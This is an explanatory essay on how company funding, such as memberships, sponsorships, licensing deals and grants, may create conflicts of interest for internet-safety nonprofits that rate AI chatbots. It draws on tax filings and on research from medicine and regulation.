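# Industry funding and conflicts of interest in internet-safety nonprofits that evaluate AI

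## Which internet-safety nonprofits evaluate AI, and who pays them?

Internet-safety nonprofits advise the public, rate products or campaign to keep people, especially children, safe online. Most first focused on older concerns, such as violent video games or bullying on social media. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, they have also worked on artificial intelligence. They write parents' guides to chatbots, test AI products for risks to teenagers, survey families and comment on AI in the press. Many also take money from OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies that make these products.

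The public can usually find out that a company has a financial tie to one of these nonprofits, meaning any payment or benefit to the organisation or its staff, but the amount is much harder to find. Companies pay partly for good publicity and partly because they need outside knowledge of grooming and abuse imagery, and small charities need the income. But parents, reporters and lawmakers often treat these groups as independent judges of AI, so it matters who pays them, how much and in what form.

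### What the groups do about AI

ConnectSafely, a small nonprofit in Silicon Valley, mainly writes guides. Its chief executive, Larry Magid, is also a technology journalist who writes weekly for the San Jose Mercury News and hosts a twice-weekly ConnectSafely Report on CBS News Radio, according to ConnectSafely's *Larry Magid (short bio)*. In *I asked ChatGPT to Help Write an AI Safety Guide*, a newspaper article from April 2023, Magid (2023) described putting together a parents' guide to generative AI, which produces text and images. He was impressed by the chatbots but worried about their mistakes, such as ChatGPT's false claim that he had won an Emmy. ConnectSafely has since produced a guide to Meta's chatbot and a Parent and Teen Guide to Generative AI. Magid (2026) mentioned the second guide in *AI Isn’t Human, But It Can Feel as Though It Is*, a column about young people who come to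 rely on chatbots that seem to understand them.

The Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), in Washington, brings companies, officials and other nonprofits together and commissions research. The polling firm Kantar surveyed parents and teenagers for FOSI and found them mostly optimistic about generative AI, according to a summary in ConnectSafely's *News & Analysis*. In September 2025, FOSI also published a parents' guide to ChatGPT (FOSI, 2025). It told parents that ChatGPT had no parental controls of its own at the time, showed them how to stop OpenAI from training on a child's conversations, and warned about invented facts, plagiarism and harmful content. The guide is useful as a manual, but FOSI worked largely from OpenAI's help pages and public surveys, and reported no tests of how the chatbot answers, for example, a distressed fourteen-year-old.

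Common Sense Media, which made its name with age ratings for films and games, now also tests AI products and publishes risk ratings for them, such as "moderate", "high" and "unacceptable". In May 2025 it recommended that nobody under 18 use AI companions, chatbots that play the part of a friend (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *How Common Sense Media Is Fighting for Kids*, 2025). In October 2026 its testers found that safeguards OpenAI had promised for a teenage version of ChatGPT did not work as described (Dupré, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, 2026). The group also writes school lessons about the kinds of products it grades and lobbies for laws to regulate them.

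Two further groups deal with AI because offenders use it to make sexual images of children. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds such images and works to get them off the internet. Thorn, an American charity, builds technology against child sexual abuse. It worked with Meta on a website about sextortion (blackmail over sexual images), according to Meta's *Building the child protection ecosystem*. Both groups exert influence through companies and policy rather than by grading chatbots for parents. OpenAI's *Introducing the Child Safety Blueprint* (2026), which presents the company's proposals against AI-enabled sexual exploitation of children, credits Thorn among the organisations whose feedback the company used.

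Fairplay, a campaign group that says it takes no money from corporations, responded to the same blueprint on the day it came out. In Fairplay's *Statement on OpenAI Child Safety Blueprint* (2026), the group's director, Josh Golin, accused OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of offering "only half-measures in an attempt to quiet public outrage". Thorn and Fairplay could have responded differently even if their finances had been identical, because the blueprint dealt with sexual exploitation, which is Thorn's whole subject, while Fairplay complained that OpenAI had ignored a range of other harms.

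### What a conflict of interest is

The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. Dennis Thompson, a political theorist at Harvard, set it out in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1993. He defined it as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as financial gain, tends to sway a professional's judgement about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research, more than it should. The US Institute of Medicine kept the two interests in its 2009 report *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice*, and defined the conflict as circumstances that create a risk of undue influence.

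For an internet-safety nonprofit, the primary interest is sound advice to families. The secondary interest may be a grant, a seat on a company's advisory council or early access to a product. Thompson stressed that secondary interests are usually legitimate. A charity has to pay its staff, for example, and its income is a problem only when it gets more weight in a judgement than it deserves.

On this definition, a conflict of interest exists before the group publishes anything. Bias is a systematic distortion in what the group then publishes. A reviewer who takes OpenAI's money has a conflict even if they rate ChatGPT accurately, and a reviewer who dislikes technology may be biased without taking anyone's money. Showing that a group receives company money therefore establishes a risk of bias but doesn't prove it. The definition also avoids arguments about character, because it depends on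 payments, which outsiders can see, rather than motives, which they rarely can.

Conflicts also differ in severity, which the Institute of Medicine proposed judging by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it would do. Undue influence is more likely when the secondary interest is more valuable, the relationship is longer and closer, and the professional has more discretion. Discretion varies a great deal among these groups. An IWF analyst who decides whether an image is criminal under British law has fairly little. The writer of a parents' guide has more, because they choose the tone, the order and what to leave out, and no reader could call any one of those choices an error.

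### How the money arrives

Membership is the most visible funding route. OpenAI joined FOSI as a member company on June 22, 2026. FOSI credited the company with "a sustained commitment to youth safety" in *The Family Online Safety Institute Welcomes OpenAI as Newest Member* (2026) and named no fee. OpenAI is also a member of the IWF, which publishes a statement from the company that gives no sum. FOSI published its guide to ChatGPT nine months before OpenAI joined, so a membership fee from OpenAI is unlikely to explain anything in it.

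Other AI companies already had ties to the institute, though. ProPublica's *Family Online Safety Institute Us* lists FOSI's board and gives figures from its Form 990, the annual return most US charities must file. In 2024 Tami Bhaumik chaired the board, and Emily Cashman Kirstein and Liz Thomas were members. All three also appear on the board of the Tech Coalition, an association of 60 companies that works against child sexual exploitation. Tech Coalition's *Annual transparency report 2025* lists their employers as Roblox, Google and Microsoft, respectively. FOSI took in $2,581,018 in 2024, about 60 percent of it from contributions and 40 percent from payments for services. These categories do not separate membership fees from other income.

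The Tech Coalition, by comparison, does not claim to be independent of industry. Its board is made up of company executives, including one from OpenAI. It has membership tiers, and the members that give the most support help to "shape priorities", in the coalition's words. Readers of a Tech Coalition statement therefore know roughly whose view it is. FOSI describes itself as a convener of industry, government and nonprofits, so readers have to look up its board to learn how large a part companies play.

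Sponsorship attaches a company's name to an organisation or programme, as with Meta's national sponsorship of the National PTA, the American parent-teacher association. Companies may also pay an honorarium, which is a fee for a person's or group's time. *Working the Refs*, an investigation by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group critical of the large technology companies, reports that Meta said in 2017 that ConnectSafely received an honorarium for its place on the company's Safety Advisory Council. Meta said this when it launched Messenger Kids, a messaging app for children under 13. Magid has said openly that ConnectSafely advises Facebook and receives support from it. Neither side has made the amount clear. Meta still names ConnectSafely on *Our expert partners*, a page for parents, so the group gets exposure as well as money.

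Licensing and distribution deals bring Common Sense Media much larger sums. Cable and streaming companies pay to show its ratings of films and programmes on their services. The Chronicle of Philanthropy put the group's budget at $34 million in 2025, with about half of its revenue from philanthropy. The year before, some $10 million, just under a third of its revenue, came from 21 distribution partners. Common Sense counts OpenAI as a partner because of a deal announced in January 2025 to produce AI training for teachers, and declined to give the financial terms. It says it keeps its editorial independence, meaning that partners have no say over what it publishes. Its founder, Jim Steyer, says he tells companies that the group will both work with them and criticise them. A for-profit subsidiary also holds stakes of $250,000 or less in each of about ten educational-technology companies, and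 the parent nonprofit hopes to share in any gains.

Thorn sells software called Safer, which helps platforms detect abuse imagery, and its website menu lists "For Platforms" first among its solutions. A sale differs from a gift because the company gets a working tool in return and would presumably buy it even from a vendor it disliked. But Thorn still has to keep its customers, and it comments on the conduct of the companies that might buy its tools. It is also on friendly terms with AI developers. Its chief executive, Julie Cordua, appeared at an OpenAI event on protecting children with AI, which De Guzman (2026, *OpenAI Forum*) presented on Thorn's blog.

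Companies also make grants. In *Supporting research on AI and children's safety* (November 2026), OpenAI committed $2 million to a research network on AI and children, under a charter that leaves researchers in control of their conclusions and provides for publishing negative results. The recipients are scientists, but a grant to an internet-safety nonprofit could have the same terms.

A pooled fund combines money from several donors. One recipient is Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST), a nonprofit that gives away software for finding and reporting child abuse imagery. It started in February 2025 with more than $27 million from an initiative of Alphabet (Google's parent company), OpenAI, Roblox and Discord, according to Bloomberg Law's *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online* (2025). Some of that money may have come from foundations, since ROOST's *Who we work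 with* lists the Knight Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation as founding partners alongside the four companies. The companies provide engineers' expertise as well as cash, according to Engadget's *Roblox, Discord, OpenAI and Google found new child safety group*. Pooling reduces any single donor's influence but does much less about interests the donors share. If all the companies in a pool dislike the same proposed law, the recipient faces the same pressure as it would without pooling.

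Money can also come from foundations linked to a company, and the links vary in strength. Common Sense Media lists among its funders the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and his wife, Priscilla Chan. The link to Meta is through Zuckerberg's fortune and his position at the company. Common Sense Media's founder, Jim Steyer, has still called Meta "the poster child for irresponsible behavior, period".

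The OpenAI Foundation is much closer to its company. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which became the OpenAI Foundation and kept control of the for-profit business under a restructuring that the attorneys general of California and Delaware accepted in October 2025. The Foundation's first legal duty is to a charitable mission, but nearly the same people run both organizations. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by campaigners who think the arrangement has failed. The two exceptions are Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. If a nonprofit takes a grant from the Foundation and then rates ChatGPT, its donor controls the company that makes the product, so it makes sense to count the grant as a financial tie to OpenAI.

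### How much one payment matters

A sum of money means little until one knows what else the recipient lives on. Dependence share is the part of an organisation's yearly income that comes from one company, or from one industry:

dependence share = money from the company (or industry) ÷ total income in the same year

Suppose a company gives $100,000 to each of four groups, and that the gift forms part of the yearly income in the table.

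| Recipient | Yearly income | Dependence share of a $100,000 gift |
|---|---|---|
| ConnectSafely (2024) | $784,500 | 12.7% |
| FOSI (2024) | $2,581,018 | 3.9% |
| A group with an income of $20 million | $20,000,000 | 0.5% |
| Common Sense Media (2025 budget) | about $34 million | 0.3% |

The same cheque is about 25 times as important to ConnectSafely as to the $20 million group. It might pay for one employee at the larger group whom the people writing the ratings have never met, but it would cover more than two-thirds of the vice president's pay at ConnectSafely.

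ProPublica's *Connectsafely Inc* covers ConnectSafely's tax returns for 2015 to 2024. In 2024 the group spent $673,139, twice what it spent in 2015. Pay and benefits for two people, Magid and the vice president, Maureen Kochan, made up 57.5 percent of that. Magid's pay was $218,708. These salaries are not unusual for experienced people in Silicon Valley, but they are such a large share of spending that a lasting fall in income would soon affect Magid, who writes the columns.

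The returns do not show who the donors are, because US law lets most charities keep those names out of the public copy. It is therefore impossible to tell from the returns what share of ConnectSafely's income comes from Meta, or from technology companies as a whole. The type of income is also unclear. In 2023 the group reported $612,632 as revenue from services and nothing as contributions. In 2024 it reported $703,602 as contributions and nothing from services. The most likely explanation is that the group relabelled the same kind of money, since its work does not seem to have changed. But a fee for services suggests a different relationship from a gift, so the two returns give different impressions of how the group is funded.

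Income also varies widely from year to year in a group this small. ConnectSafely took in $411,714 in 2021 and $938,843 in 2022, so a $100,000 gift would have been 24 percent of its income in the first year and 11 percent in the second. An average over several years is more reliable. The group's income averaged about $563,000 a year over the whole decade, and the same gift would be 18 percent of that.

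ConnectSafely's finances left it better able than FOSI to risk offending a donor, even though it looks more exposed on dependence share alone. It ended 2024 with a surplus of $111,361 and net assets of $1.73 million, enough to cover two and a half years at that year's rate of spending. It could have lost a $100,000 donor and still broken even. FOSI had more than three times the income but ran a deficit of $86,631, and its net assets of $453,755 would have covered about two months' spending. The same loss would have more than doubled its deficit.

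The share also depends on whether one measures it for a company or for an industry. Common Sense Media's 21 distribution partners paid an average of roughly $480,000 each, around 1.4 percent of its budget. The group could lose one such partner without much financial difficulty, but all 21 together account for nearly 30 percent, so a position that annoyed most of them would be expensive. The partners include cable and streaming companies, so the share from AI developers must be smaller, but Common Sense has not published that figure.

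Some groups have practically one donor. The Stop Child Predators Partnership, a charity that has supported tougher penalties and closer monitoring for sex offenders, raised about $125,000 in 2023 and 2024, and 99.9 percent of it came from Meta, according to Issue One's *New tax documents detail how Big Tech underwrites advocacy efforts*. Meta gave $50,410 in 2023 and $75,000 in 2024. The second amount would be about 0.2 percent of Common Sense Media's budget. Issue One campaigns for stricter rules on technology companies and chose its cases accordingly, but the figures come from tax filings. The case shows how little money it takes to become a group's only real funder, but Issue One does not report that the Partnership has evaluated any AI product, so the case is not evidence about the quality of any group's chatbot ratings.

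Its sister organisation, the Stop Child Predators Coalition, raised $210,000 in 2023, all of it from NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Alphabet and Meta. The Coalition's dependence share that year was 100 percent if NetChoice's money counts as the industry's, but zero if only direct gifts from individual companies count. A search for company names can therefore miss most of the money. The Coalition raised another $95,000 in 2024, and Issue One could not immediately identify the donors.

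## How could company money change what a nonprofit says about AI?

A high dependence share makes a group vulnerable to a donor, but it doesn't explain how the donor's money could affect a guide or a rating. Most obviously, a company could threaten to end a grant unless the group drops a criticism. Money can also influence a group in at least six less obvious ways, most of which require neither an instruction from the company nor dishonesty in the group. Even if all six were happening, a director could truthfully say that no funder has ever told the group what to write.

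### Choosing groups that already agree

A company can fund groups whose views already suit it. Nobody changes their mind, but the funded groups can afford to publish more, so the public hears more of one side. Holman and Bruner (2017) called this "industrial selection" in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* and took their main example from heart medicine.

In the late 1970s cardiologists disagreed about drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's team at Harvard thought the drugs could be dangerous and tested them by counting deaths, which took years. Two other researchers, Morganroth and Winkle, counted irregular heartbeats instead, which took days or weeks. Drug companies chose to work with Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle found a potentially deadly side effect and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth, whose views had not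 changed since the companies hired him, published a great deal and became influential. Counting irregular heartbeats became the default method, even for researchers without industry money. In 1989 a large trial showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die. Estimates of the deaths they caused run to tens of thousands or more.

Perhaps the money had swayed these researchers without their noticing. To rule that out, Holman and Bruner built a computer model in which funding cannot affect anyone's judgement. Each simulated community has 20 researchers, who choose between withholding a drug and giving it. Withholding it is better: patients do well 50 percent of the time without the drug and 45 percent of the time with it. A round goes like this:

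1. Each researcher runs trials of the option they currently think better. Some run about 50 trials a round and others up to 100.
2. They count successes by their own method. Methods differ, so one researcher might find that the drug works 42 percent of the time and another 49 percent.
3. They revise their beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, using their own results and those of colleagues in their network.
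4. Occasionally (with a 2 percent chance) a researcher leaves and a newcomer arrives. The newcomer learns a method from an existing researcher, most probably from one who runs many trials.

The company then funds every researcher who meets one condition:

drug's success rate by the researcher's method > drug's average success rate + T

With the threshold T set at 3 percentage points, the company funds extra trials for anyone whose method puts the drug above 48 percent. The extra results influence colleagues immediately and make newcomers more likely to learn the funded method. In the simulations, funding made communities less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding lowered the chances further. Every researcher reported their results honestly. The community went wrong because its members took each other's results at face value, while the company decided which methods would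 produce most of them.

The effect occurred only when researchers used different methods, because otherwise the company had nobody to favour. A public funder didn't necessarily help. It made matters worse when it backed the most productive researchers, because company money had helped make them productive. It did better when it ignored the trials that the company had paid for.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, objected that no real company knows in advance what each scientist's method will show. They built a model in which the company learns this from the results of the scientists it funds, and the selection bias still appeared. Adding a second funder that gave out money at random counteracted much of it. The objection is even weaker for internet-safety nonprofits, because a company can read years of a group's guides before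 funding it.

Suppose ten groups each publish ten items a year about children and chatbots. Five stress parental controls, as companies such as Meta also like to do, and five want companies to redesign the product. Each side publishes 50 items, half the total. A company then funds the first five groups, which double their output to 100 items. Their share rises to 100 out of 150, or 67 percent, though no group has changed its view. If an eleventh group starts up and copies an existing one with a probability proportional to that group's output, as in Holman and Bruner's model, it has a two-in-three chance of stressing parental controls. If it does, and company funding lets it publish 20 items as well, the share reaches 71 percent.

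Unlike the heart drugs, which either saved lives or didn't, parental controls and better design can both help children. A company that selects which nonprofits to fund is therefore more likely to give the public a lopsided picture than a false belief. Someone who studied a single group couldn't detect this selection, but the company's list of grantees would be evidence of it if few or none of them wanted redesign.

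Zócalo Public Square's *How Powerful Interests Use Science to Sway Public Opinion* describes how the sugar industry funded Harvard researchers who already blamed fat for heart disease. The researchers claimed that the money made no difference to their research. Even if that is true, the industry would still have benefited by funding people whose existing views suited it.

### Steering topics

Companies can also pay for work on particular subjects. Suppose one offers a nonprofit a grant to write a guide to a chatbot's parental controls. The guide is accurate and useful, but writing it leaves staff less time to examine the chatbot's design. After several such grants, the nonprofit knows a lot about parental controls but has little to say about other subjects.

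*Industrial Distraction* (Freeborn and O'Connor, 2024) analyses how companies mislead the public with accurate, often high-quality research. The research usually draws attention away from a harm's known industrial cause and towards another possible cause. Coca-Cola, for example, funded research on the link between obesity and lack of exercise. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) argues that technology companies similarly shift attention from the design of their products to the behaviour of users. Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or facilitated research on "nudges", such as labels that discourage people from sharing false posts. The labels may well work, but research on them reveals little about the algorithms that spread the posts.

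Steering is hard to spot in advice to families, because a parents' guide may focus on settings simply because parents can't redesign a chatbot. A better sign would be a change in a group's mix of topics after a grant, especially in what it tells lawmakers, who can influence design.

A nonprofit may also adapt to its funder's priorities without being asked. OpenGlobalRights' *Unpacking funder influence over digital rights nonprofits* reports on a 2023 workshop of 30 people from nonprofits, funders and universities. The organisers wrote that if a funder changes its priorities, nonprofits that depend on it may feel they have to follow, even if the funder neither knows nor intends this.

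### Self-censorship before renewal

A nonprofit might finish a harsh review of a company's chatbot in October, two months before its grant from that company comes up for renewal. Even if nobody at the company has complained or seen the review, the director, thinking about next year's salaries, might soften the summary or hold the review until January, and the company may never find out.

Proposals for professional AI audits raise the same worry. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), an auditor might believe that future work or continued access depends on favourable findings. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, point out that developers can choose among evaluators, which rewards lenient ones with repeat business. They compare this to the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when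 banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could take a security elsewhere if it didn't get the top grade. The pressure on an internet-safety nonprofit is probably weaker, since no company needs a good parents' guide to sell its chatbot. But a company that wants a nonprofit partner has several to choose from.

In research on nonprofits by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, 37 percent of participants said they had curtailed their advocacy, campaigning or communications because of explicit or implicit funding restrictions, according to Irish Legal News' *Non-profits ‘self-censoring’ due to funding fears, research finds*. Participants mainly feared losing state money, so the figure is weak evidence of how common the problem is with company grants.

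If a nonprofit censors itself to protect its funding, it should criticize the donor less often in the months before a renewal and more often afterwards, or once it has found another source of income. A draft that was harsher than the published version would be stronger evidence, but outsiders seldom see drafts.

### Returning a favour

People tend to repay gifts, even when they have nothing further to gain. Malmendier and Schmidt (2012) tested this in *You Owe Me*, using a situation similar to that of a reviewer who advises parents. Participants received a fixed wage to choose one of two products on behalf of a client. Before each choice, one of the producers could give the participant a small sum. Everyone was anonymous and changed partners after each round, so choosing a producer's product couldn't earn the participant another gift from that producer.

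Almost half of the participants chose the giver's product even when it was clearly worse, while fewer than 10 percent chose the worse product when there were no gifts. The effect was smaller when participants were buying for themselves, and it disappeared when the giver's product was much worse. Participants believed that gifts influenced other people more than themselves.

The larger gift had less effect in the American Economic Association's *You owe me* (2017). The 740 participants favoured the giver 68 percent of the time after the ordinary gift and 50 percent of the time after one three times as large, perhaps because they had expected the larger gift and so felt less grateful for it. If this holds outside the laboratory, dependence share is a poor guide to reciprocity, and a modest honorarium or a pleasant trip to a company's headquarters could matter more than its price suggests. But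 the participants were students with no professional reputation at stake, while a nonprofit's director has one and has had years to get used to gifts.

Reciprocity and self-censorship would both make a group kinder to its donor than to a rival company with the same faults. If the group learned that no more money was coming, self-censorship driven by fear of losing a grant should end at once, but gratitude could last for some time.

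### Keeping access

Groups that evaluate AI need things only the developer can give them, such as early versions of a product, conversations with engineers, and data on how teenagers use it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe the models risk losing that access. A group that values its access may avoid annoying the company even if it has never taken any money. Access also costs the company little and doesn't appear on the group's tax return.

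Social media companies have shown how much control they have over research that depends on their data. Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to study its platforms. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, after it used data collected from the site to report a rise in hate speech. When companies do share data, they can choose with whom and on what terms. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a study in which Meta worked with academics but had to approve every experimental design. The project's outside observer called this "independence by permission". In another project, Meta agreed to provide data about teenage users but barred the researchers from asking for the specific content that the teenagers saw, so the researchers can't find out which content does harm, however honest they are.

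Contracts can have a similar effect. A developer may reasonably want to check a report for confidential information before publication, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that overly restrictive review could delay disclosures or discourage evaluators from raising concerns.

How much a nonprofit needs a company's cooperation depends on what it is studying. Anyone can open an account and see how ChatGPT answers a distressed teenager, so a group that rates chatbots by talking to them can keep working if it loses its contacts at the company. A group that wants to know how many teenagers have such conversations depends on OpenAI for that information. A group protecting its access would probably criticise what any user could see and keep quiet about what it learned in private. The clearest sign of this pressure would be a company no longer giving critics early versions after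 a bad review.

### Amplifying friendly voices

A company can make a group more prominent without paying it. It can link to the group's guide from its own website, invite the director to speak at a launch, or give reporters the director's number. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that industries have a history of finding and promoting favourable work by independent academics. They also describe "performative collaboration", in which a company works with outside researchers largely for good publicity.

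In the ten-group example, suppose the company also promotes the items on parental controls, so that each reaches twice as many readers as an item on redesign. The share of reading about parental controls then rises from 67 to 80 percent, again without anyone changing their mind. Researchers could detect this by comparing the company's press releases with everything a group has published. If the company quotes the group's praise and never its complaints, the public will think the group is friendlier to the company than it is.

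### The case for taking company money

Defenders of company funding can accept much of this and still think the groups should take the money. Every donor prefers groups it agrees with, and the foundations and individuals who support critics of the industry presumably like what those critics say. If a company funds a group that has always believed in parental controls, the group's later enthusiasm for them is no sign of bias. This is a good defence of the group but a weaker one of the funding's overall effect, because the company is selling the product under discussion and may have far more to spend than the critics' donors.

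Company money also pays for work that might not otherwise exist. Parents rarely pay for safety guides, so without company support a small charity may publish no guide at all, rather than a more independent one. In the ten-group example, the groups that want redesign still publish their 50 items, and the public gets 50 extra items on parental controls, many of which may be useful. Whether anyone is worse off depends on how people read. A parent looking up advice on one setting benefits from the extra items. A legislator who has time for only ten items now sees, on average, between three and four about redesign, down from five before the funding.

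An evaluator who can talk to a chatbot's engineers will misunderstand fewer features and may get a fault fixed before any child encounters it. Even Bak-Coleman and colleagues don't want to cut academics off from industry, because collaboration provides data they couldn't otherwise get and helps turn research into better products. A fault that a company quietly fixes may never appear in a published review, so counting public criticisms will underrate a group that works this way. Outsiders also can't distinguish such a group from one that raised no concerns.

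Defenders can add that a safety group and its donors both have a reason to protect the group's independence. Parents and reporters would stop listening to a group known for flattering its donors, and its praise would then be useless to the donors too. But reputation works best as a safeguard where mistakes come to light quickly. Credit-rating agencies also had reputations to protect, and the flaws in their ratings were exposed only when the housing market collapsed. If a parents' guide leaves something out, readers may never notice.

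Many funders don't interfere. One participant in the OpenGlobalRights workshop described a funder that let the nonprofit shape a report freely and asked only that its own brand be visible. But overall, participants rated their autonomy near the middle of the scale, and some described funders who made them describe projects in corporate language.

### Telling the accounts apart

These accounts make different predictions. In the table, "pressure" covers self-censorship, reciprocity and the wish to keep access.

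| What to look at | If companies select groups that agree | If money or access puts pressure on groups | If money mainly pays for better work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group's position before and after the first payment | No change | Softer on the donor | No change, or a change with new evidence to explain it |
| The donor's product and a rival's with the same fault | Same treatment | Donor gets off more lightly | Same treatment |
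| The months before a renewal | No pattern | Less criticism of the donor | No pattern |
| What happens when funding ends | Less output, same views | More criticism, at once or gradually | Less output, with less detail |
| Applicants the company turned down | Mostly critics | No clear prediction | Weaker proposals, whatever the applicants' views |

Steering is hard to classify because a group may change its subjects without changing its opinion on any of them. It is also easy to confuse with selection. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) found that industry ties were more common in some areas of social media research than in others. They couldn't tell whether the ties had changed scientists' priorities or companies had picked scientists whose priorities already suited them. Finding out would require following the same scientists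 from before their first payment.

The last row of the table is the hardest to fill in, because companies don't usually publish lists of the groups they have refused. A company with more good applicants than money could avoid this problem by choosing among them by lottery. Researchers could then compare what the groups that did and didn't get funding published over the next few years. Because the choice was random, a consistent difference in how the two sets of groups treated the company would be an effect of the funding.

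## How strong is the evidence that funding changes conclusions?

Companies don't choose whom to fund at random, so researchers have to compare company-funded work with other work and try to rule out other explanations for any difference. They have done this for drug trials, comments on federal regulations, reviews of research on sugary drinks, and research on social media. Company-funded work is usually more favorable to the company, but it is much less clear how often the money is the reason. The best study of nonprofits gives fairly good evidence that gifts affect which subjects nonprofits comment on, and weaker evidence that gifts affect what they say.

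### Drug trials

Medicine has by far the most data. The standard summary is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Lundh and colleagues published in 2017 for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. They gathered 75 papers that had each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Lundh and colleagues expressed the difference as a risk ratio:

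risk ratio = share of company-sponsored studies that favour the product ÷ share of other studies that favour it

Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report favourable results on whether the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, a ratio of 1.34 would mean that 67 percent of the sponsored ones did. Most of those would presumably have been favourable whoever paid. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

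The review also found that results and conclusions agreed less often in sponsored studies, so some authors drew conclusions that were more favourable than their data. The review is almost uninformative on harms, which matter most to an internet-safety nonprofit. Only four papers compared them, and the confidence interval was 0.64 to 2.93, which is compatible with sponsored studies being either much less or much more favourable.

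Industry-sponsored medical studies did as well as other studies on most standard checks of quality, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. But a company can still influence the result through the study's design. For instance, some trials test only whether a drug is about as good as a rival, which is easier than showing that it is better. In *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored*, 55 of 57 company-funded trials of this type got the result the company wanted.

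Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe something similar in research on Facebook. A study by Meta of the platform's benefits for well-being used a lenient threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.1). Meta's later work with academics on the 2020 election used a stricter threshold, adjusted for the number of effects tested. Meta and the academics estimated that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6 percent, but they reported the result as not significant because it missed the stricter threshold, though it would have met the lenient one. The stricter threshold is good practice when researchers test many effects, so a reader of the election study alone would see nothing wrong with it.

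The Cochrane figures show an association, which could arise without bias if companies fund the drugs most likely to work. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addresses this problem by examining psychiatric drugs that different sponsors had tested against the same rival drugs. If Effexor is better than Prozac, it should come out ahead about as often whoever funds the trial. In trials comparing the two, Effexor came out ahead in 12 of the 14 funded solely by its maker, Wyeth, but in only one of the three with other funding, according to ScienceBlog.

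Three trials is a very small sample. If the 13 wins were distributed at random among the 17 trials, those three would have one win or none about 12 percent of the time. But the same pattern held across Oostrom's data, where a drug looked substantially more effective when its maker sponsored the trial. This is the best evidence in any of these fields that sponsorship itself changes published findings. Part of the explanation was publication bias, meaning that trials with disappointing results were less likely to be published. Registering trials in advance may help, because it makes missing ones easier to notice. Internet-safety nonprofits have no such register, so outsiders would not know if one of them withheld a critical review of a chatbot.

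The effect doesn't appear everywhere. *Funding has no effect on clinical outcomes of total joint arthroplasty* found no difference in studies of new technology for joint replacements.

### Nonprofits and federal rules

*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) examined organisations much more like internet-safety nonprofits. It looked at what American nonprofits told federal regulators after receiving money from large companies' foundations. An agency that wants to make a rule usually has to publish a draft and consider public comments. It may give extra weight to a nonprofit that agrees with a company, because it assumes the two have different interests.

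The difficulty is that companies tend to give to groups in their own field. The drug company Bayer is likely to fund health charities, and both are likely to comment on health rules, even if neither has any influence on the other. Bertrand and colleagues dealt with this in several steps:

1. They listed the gifts. Corporate foundations must report their grants to the tax authorities, so Bertrand and colleagues took the returns of foundations linked to the largest American companies and matched the recipients to a national list of nonprofits by name, city and state.
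2. They collected the comments that companies and nonprofits had posted on the government's website between 2003 and 2016. For each company, nonprofit and year, they recorded whether both had commented on the same rule.
3. They compared each pair with itself. Did Bayer and a particular charity comment on the same rule more often just after a gift than in other years? A lasting shared interest can't explain such a difference, because it is present in every year.
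4. They allowed for busy years. A growing nonprofit might attract more gifts and also comment on more rules, so they adjusted for how active each company and each nonprofit was in each year.
5. They looked at gifts made in the year after the comments. If the pair had simply become interested in the same subject at about the same time, those later gifts should also go together with joint comments.

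The comparison in step 3 amounts to this equation:

chance of a joint comment = the pair's usual level + the year's usual level + β × (1 if there was a recent gift, otherwise 0)

β is the change associated with a "recent" gift, meaning one made in the same year or the year before. A company and a nonprofit commented on the same rule in 0.175 percent of all possible combinations of company, nonprofit and year. The estimate of β shrank as the comparison became stricter.

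| What the comparison allows for | β, in percentage points | β relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| The year only | 1.167 | 667% |
| The year, the company and the nonprofit | 0.727 | 415% |
| The year and each pair's usual behaviour (step 3) | 0.133 | 76% |
| Each pair's usual behaviour and busy years (step 4) | 0.080 | 46% |

When Bertrand and colleagues compared each pair of company and nonprofit with itself over time, the original association shrank by nearly nine-tenths. Most of it came from companies giving to groups that tended to comment on the same rules anyway. A reporter who notices that a company's grantees often comment alongside it is mostly seeing this selection effect. The remaining increase is still large relative to a very low starting point. It amounts to about one extra instance of both commenting on the same rule for every 750 cases in which a nonprofit had a recent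 gift from a company.

The timing suggests that the gift itself matters. Joint comments rose sharply after a company's first gift to a nonprofit, and in the strictest comparison they were not associated with gifts made a year later.

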